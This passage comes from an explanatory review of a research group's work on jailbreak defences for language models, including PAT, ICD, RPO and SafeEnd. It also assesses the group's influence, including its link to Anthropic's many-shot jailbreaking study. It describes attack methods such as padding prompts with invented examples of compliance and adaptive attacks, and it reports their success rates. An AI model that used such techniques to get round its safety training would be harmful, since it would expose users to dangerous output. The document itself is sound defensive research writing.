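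The simulated attacker is also weaker than the one in image training, which builds a separate attack for each picture. PAT uses one piece of attack text for all 25 requests and revises it alongside the prefix. This reduces computation, but the prefix may never be trained against the attack that would be most effective against it.

PAT cut the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B, another small open model. With ICD, the rates were 16.8% and 1.2%. PAT also worked against kinds of attack that were not used in its training. MT-Bench scores on the two models rose slightly, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.3 points.

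A prefix built on Vicuna models also protected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights are not public. The drop in benchmark scores was more noticeable here, with GPT-4 falling from 9.32 to 8.77 on MT-Bench and GPT-3.5 from 64.6 to 60.8 on MMLU.

### What if the attacker knows about the defence?

These figures come from tests where the attacker did not tailor the attack to PAT. Mo and colleagues argued that full robustness to an attacker who knows everything is "an ideal goal rather than a practical one". They proposed aiming instead for robustness in a grey-box setting, where key parts of the defence stay hidden.

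The assumption is reasonable for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, as long as the prefix doesn't leak. It makes less sense for a model that anyone can download, since a user can leave the prefix out.

Mo and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker knows both the model and the defence. The table shows their results averaged over the four attacks that appear in both sets of tests.

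| Model | No defence | PAT, grey-box | PAT, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 74.5% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40.8% | 1.0% | 12.3% |

PAT still helps a good deal, but attacks succeed more than ten times as often as in the grey-box tests. Individual success rates range from 9% to 37%.

ICD's figures vary even more. One automated attack on Vicuna-7B has a 0% success rate against ICD in the PAT paper but 81% in the adaptive test from 2023. A low attack success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that either defence works.

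Zhou, Li and Wang developed RPO, a method closely related to PAT, at about the same time and described it in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024). RPO also learns protective text against a simulated attacker, but it chooses the most damaging attack from a set. Zhou and colleagues warned that tuning PAT on a single attack "may limit transferability".

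*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested RPO with strong adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time despite RPO's wider training. The paper's result is for RPO, not PAT, but PAT was trained against a narrower attacker, so it would be surprising if it did much better.

### Correcting answers and retrieving examples

Two later papers also steer a model through its prompt, but make the prompt's contents depend on the query. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that review their own answers. It treats each attempt as a triple of query, answer and score, much like the data developers use to train models on human preferences, but the triples go in the prompt and the model's weights stay fixed.

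Their theory covers a task much simpler than conversation. The query and answer are lists of numbers, and a higher score means a smaller error. For this task, they proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can have weights that let it improve its answer in the same way as a step of training on ranked answers. Their construction uses N − 1 blocks of layers to rank N answers. The proof does not show that chatbots have learned such weights. In experiments on the same kind of task, small transformers learned to improve their answers but did much worse when the scores were unreliable.

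The group's practical method, Checking-as-Context, has the model answer, check its answer and then answer again with the check in its context. On Vicuna-7B, it cut the success rate of one attack from 95% to 1%, and of another from 91% to 29%. It also reduced social bias in most of the categories the group tested. However, a model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve its answers even when its checks were nearly all correct.

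Safety Context Retrieval, from Chen and colleagues, addresses ICD's weakness against new attacks. It starts with a pool of 50,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. When someone reports a new kind of attack, the developer adds examples of refusing it. For each query, the system finds the most similar requests in the pool and adds them to the prompt with their refusals.

The newer attack that had troubled ICD now succeeded 20.4% of the time on average, about half its rate against ICD. Another attack's average success rate fell from 58.3% to 9.7%. The developers had already added 100 examples of each attack to the pool, so these results show how well the method defends against known attacks, not new ones. Average scores on ordinary tests barely fell or rose, but with four examples per query, a test run took 81 seconds instead of 49.

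### Reasoning and a different kind of language model

In *Are Smarter LLMs Safer?*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) studied whether prompting or fine-tuning models to reason better makes them less safe. Mo's website describes the preprint as the first to reveal a trade-off between reasoning ability and safety.

Work outside the group suggests that the trade-off is real but avoidable. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* reports that better reasoning doesn't necessarily improve safety and sometimes reduces it. But in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five benchmarks.

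The group's 2026 work extends to language diffusion models, which can fill in the words of a reply in any order instead of writing from left to right, so text placed after the reply can influence it. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models for safety, privacy and fairness. Given only the user's prompt, the models produced harmful answers at most 3% of the time on average. With misleading text added, the rate reached 58% to 93% in the most damaging settings. Even adding a warning about the harm raised the rate, in one model from 3% to 36%. Safety training designed for left-to-right models may not work well on diffusion models.

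### Aims and views on risk

Members describe fairly practical aims in their papers and on their home pages. Wei describes a focus on the trustworthiness of AI, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness and "generative safety". Wei became a fellow of the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students in October 2023, and has also led a two-year project on safety testing and defence, funded by the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, and co-written a position paper calling for more research on risks specific to AI agents. Mo and colleagues hoped PAT would help in "building trustworthy large language models".

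These sources contain little about extreme risks, such as losing control of advanced AI. The papers mostly define the problem as harmful, biased or private information in a model's output. Chen and colleagues cite a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extreme AI risk, but only as one of three references for a general remark that alignment is a major concern. The citation doesn't show whether any of them shares Yudkowsky's views.

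## How much has the group influenced other researchers?

Other researchers have cited the group's papers, run its methods as comparisons and built on its ideas, and several of its members now do safety research elsewhere. A citation is weak evidence of influence because it takes almost no effort. A comparison is stronger because somebody had to run the method, and reuse of an idea is stronger still, as long as the later authors say where they got it.

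### Citations

On a home page from mid-2025, Wei reports more than 200 citations for the group's 2023 jailbreak paper. Mo, in *Welcome to Yichuan Mo's Homepage!*, reports more than 400 for the 2020 paper on why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Both papers are clearly well known, but citation counts include criticism and passing mentions as well as praise. For example, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) includes the jailbreak paper in its reference list, which shows only that its authors knew of the paper.

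Counting citations by surname can also overstate the group's influence. "Wei et al., 2023" may refer to the jailbreak paper by Zeming Wei and others in the group, or to a different one by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. Anthropic's study of many-example jailbreaks cites both.

### Weight perturbation and MART in outside research

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs a network's weights as well as its training images, has the clearest record of reuse. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* builds directly on it and compares its own method with AWP versions of standard adversarial training, TRADES and RST. The paper keeps the group's limit on the size of the weight change for TRADES and RST but doubles it for standard adversarial training. It also computes the weight change in up to ten steps, whereas Wu and colleagues used one.

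The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library for attacking and defending models, also includes an AWP trainer in its *art.defences.trainer* module. Users can set how far the weights may move relative to their size and how many epochs to train before perturbing them, and can combine AWP with TRADES. The library's trainer for another method, Oracle Aligned Adversarial Training, requires an extra copy of the model for weight perturbation, so at least one later method uses the idea. It is unknown how many people use either trainer.

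In an independent study, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) tested the idea behind AWP, that a flatter loss surface around the weights is associated with greater robustness on test images. They used their own average-case and worst-case measures of flatness to compare AWP, MART, TRADES and other methods. The loss surface became less flat as robust overfitting set in, and the more robust methods tended to have flatter surfaces. The pattern also held for older, general-purpose techniques such as weight decay, which involve no attack on the weights. The results support the idea, but they show only a correlation, and the group's own tests had shown that the flattest network is not always the most robust.

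MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified pictures, did less well when other researchers tested it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared it with TRADES and standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with and without extra unlabelled pictures. TRADES beat standard training in both cases, but MART did not do so consistently. The paper also reports that MART tends to cause moderate gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead weak attacks such as PGD-20 but the network is no harder to fool. This is consistent with MART's later drop under AutoAttack.

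MART prompted further work on misclassified pictures, including *A3T*. MART's influence seems to come mainly from the question it raised and from its use as a comparison.

### Did Anthropic extend the group's attack?

The best-known claim of influence is that the AI company Anthropic built on the group's work. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, April 2024) describes an attack that fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. That month, Yifei Wang wrote that it "simply extends" the group's In-Context Attack from 5 examples to 256. Mo describes the group's paper as "Adopted at scale by Anthropic".

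Yifei Wang has a point about the attack. Anil and colleagues present it as an extension of jailbreaks that use a few examples, and cite the group's paper as earlier work of that kind. They also say their results extend the group's finding about examples that differ in topic from the final request. But they cite Rao and colleagues alongside the group, and that paper came out in May 2023, five months before the group's, so the group can't claim the few-example attack as its invention alone.

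The word "simply" leaves out most of what Anthropic added. In the tests on harmful requests, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently, so testing only five would have missed the problem. Larger attacks had only just become possible, because the longest prompts that public models could take grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

In a later version of the group's paper, which tests up to 20 examples, Wei and colleagues report a success rate of 81% on GPT-4, compared with 1% for five examples. That version cites papers from April 2024, so it is not evidence that the group was the first to use more examples.

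Anil and colleagues also found that the attack grows stronger in a regular way, following a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

Here P is the probability of a particular harmful answer, and C, α and K are constants fitted to the data. Suppose C = 8, α = 0.25 and K = 0. With 16 examples the right-hand side is 4, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2%. With 256 examples it is 2, and the probability is about 14%. A larger α means the model picks up the pattern faster. Learning from examples on tasks unrelated to safety followed the same kind of law, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to learn faster.

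Anil and colleagues used the law to tell whether a defence stops the attack or only delays it. Safety training made harmful answers less likely at the outset but hardly changed α, so an attacker could still succeed with a long enough prompt. Training on examples of the attack had the same result. They concluded that existing safety training could handle the short version of the attack but not the long one, a distinction the group did not draw in its paper.

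Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B but found that fine-tuning flattened it substantially. So Anthropic's result on training may not hold for every model or training method. Ackerman and Panickssery credit Anil and colleagues with identifying the attack, but Panickssery co-wrote the Anthropic study and so is not a neutral judge.

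The citation shows that Anthropic's researchers knew the group's paper by the time they published. It doesn't show that the paper gave them the idea, and the study's list of contributions credits Anil with developing it. Mo's word "adopted" is harder to defend, unless it means only that Anthropic studied a larger version of the attack. There is no evidence that Anthropic put any of the group's methods into a product.

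Anil and colleagues tested In-Context Defense (ICD), which puts examples of refusals at the start of the prompt. Against a prompt with 205 harmful examples, it reduced the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. Warnings placed before and after the user's prompt cut the rate to 2%, though the researchers had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary answers.

### In-Context Defense as a comparison

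Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an unrelated team led from Zhejiang University, later ran a broader test. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, they proposed SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's query. The table gives attack success rates for prompts with 32 harmful examples, using requests from HarmBench, a public test set.

| Model | No defence | ICD | SafeEnd |
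|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

Position seems to account for most of the difference. When the team moved SafeEnd's single example to the start of the prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose to 58.0%, close to ICD's. With the example in the middle of the harmful ones, the rate was 42.5%. SafeEnd also only slightly lowered Llama's average across seven tests of ordinary performance, from 33.9 to 33.6.

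The exact figures need some caution because the rate for Qwen2.5-7B without a defence, at 32 harmful examples, is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in a later test in the same paper. Kejia Chen and colleagues also leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work, and adaptive attacks have made other prompt defences much less effective. But their finding that ICD does little against attacks that use many harmful examples agrees with Anthropic's.

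Zeming Wei and colleagues in the group had already noted that a developer could attach safe examples "behind the existing conversations", which is close to SafeEnd's placement, but they did not test this. Kejia Chen and colleagues cite Wei's paper for ICD, but take their safe example from a 2026 paper that several of them co-wrote. They also explain the effect differently, treating harmful examples as a kind of temporary fine-tuning that a refusal can counteract. Anthropic's warnings, some of which also came after the query, may be another forerunner. SafeEnd is therefore good evidence that researchers recognise ICD as a baseline, but weak evidence that they reused the group's suggestion.

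*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, discussed in the previous section, is better evidence of reuse because it applies the same two-part mixture to models that accept pictures. Even here, Wei and colleagues share the credit, because they modelled their mixture on one that Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua had used earlier in 2023 to explain learning from examples.

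### Members' work elsewhere

Xingjun Ma's work at Fudan University now extends well beyond image classifiers. Xin Wang, a doctoral student whom Ma supervises with Yu-Gang Jiang, lists a survey of large-model safety, a system of AI agents for safety testing, a tool called OpenRT for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and a 2026 safety report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and five other models. Several of Xin Wang's papers apply adversarial prompt tuning to models that combine pictures and text, work fairly close to the older robustness research. Kejia Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper that Ma co-wrote on safety failures in leading language models.

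Fudan is probably the most substantial example of another institution taking up the network's interests. But it is poor evidence of the Peking University group's influence, because Ma helped start the robustness work as Yisen Wang's peer.

At MIT in 2024, Yifei Wang named adversarial learning as one of three main interests, including when alignment measures fail under attack. Most of the papers Yifei Wang listed from that period are about self-supervised learning, but one presents OODRobustBench, a test of whether adversarial robustness holds when the test data differ from the training data.

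Yifei Wang and Zeming Wei also continued the earlier robustness work without Yisen Wang. They co-wrote a 2024 paper with four others on how adversarial training relates to sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights during ordinary training to reach flatter loss surfaces.

Wei's research with Meng Sun also draws on formal methods. Wei lists a preprint with Sun on ReGA, a safeguard that uses a simplified model of what happens inside a language model, and another on reducing the safety risks of fine-tuning. Their position paper on AI agents moves further from the group's usual subject, single prompts and replies. Wei and Sun had already published together in 2023 on extracting automata, simple machines that move between a limited number of states, from networks that process language. The safeguards work therefore probably draws at least as much on Sun's formal methods as on Yisen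 Wang's adversarial training.

The link is weaker for Su, who has also spent two years as a visiting researcher at Meta. Su worked with both Yisen Wang and Jason D. Lee as an undergraduate, and there is little evidence of which of them, if either, shaped Su's later interest in the robustness, safety and interpretability of large models.

### Would the field have turned to language models anyway?

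Many robustness researchers began working on chatbots at about the same time as the group, and some started earlier. Kolter and Wong, who had documented robust overfitting with Rice in 2020, both moved into jailbreak research in 2023. In July, Zou, Kolter and colleagues introduced GCG, an influential automated attack, along with AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that the group later used. Wong and colleagues published PAIR, another automated attack, in October, the same month as the group's jailbreak paper. Croce, one of AutoAttack's two creators, co-wrote a study of adaptive jailbreaks in 2024.

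The group also depended on other researchers' work. Wei and colleagues tested ICD against the GCG and PAIR attacks, and cited a September 2023 study by Jain and colleagues to support their doubts about adversarial training for language models. They mainly compared ICD with Self-Reminder, an earlier method that defends chatbots by adding a safety instruction to the prompt.

Robustness researchers would almost certainly have moved from images to language models without the group, so that shift is poor evidence of its influence. Its specific methods provide better evidence. Papers by Anil et al. and Kejia Chen et al. both name ICD and cite the group's paper for it, and AWP had appeared in other researchers' work before the shift began.
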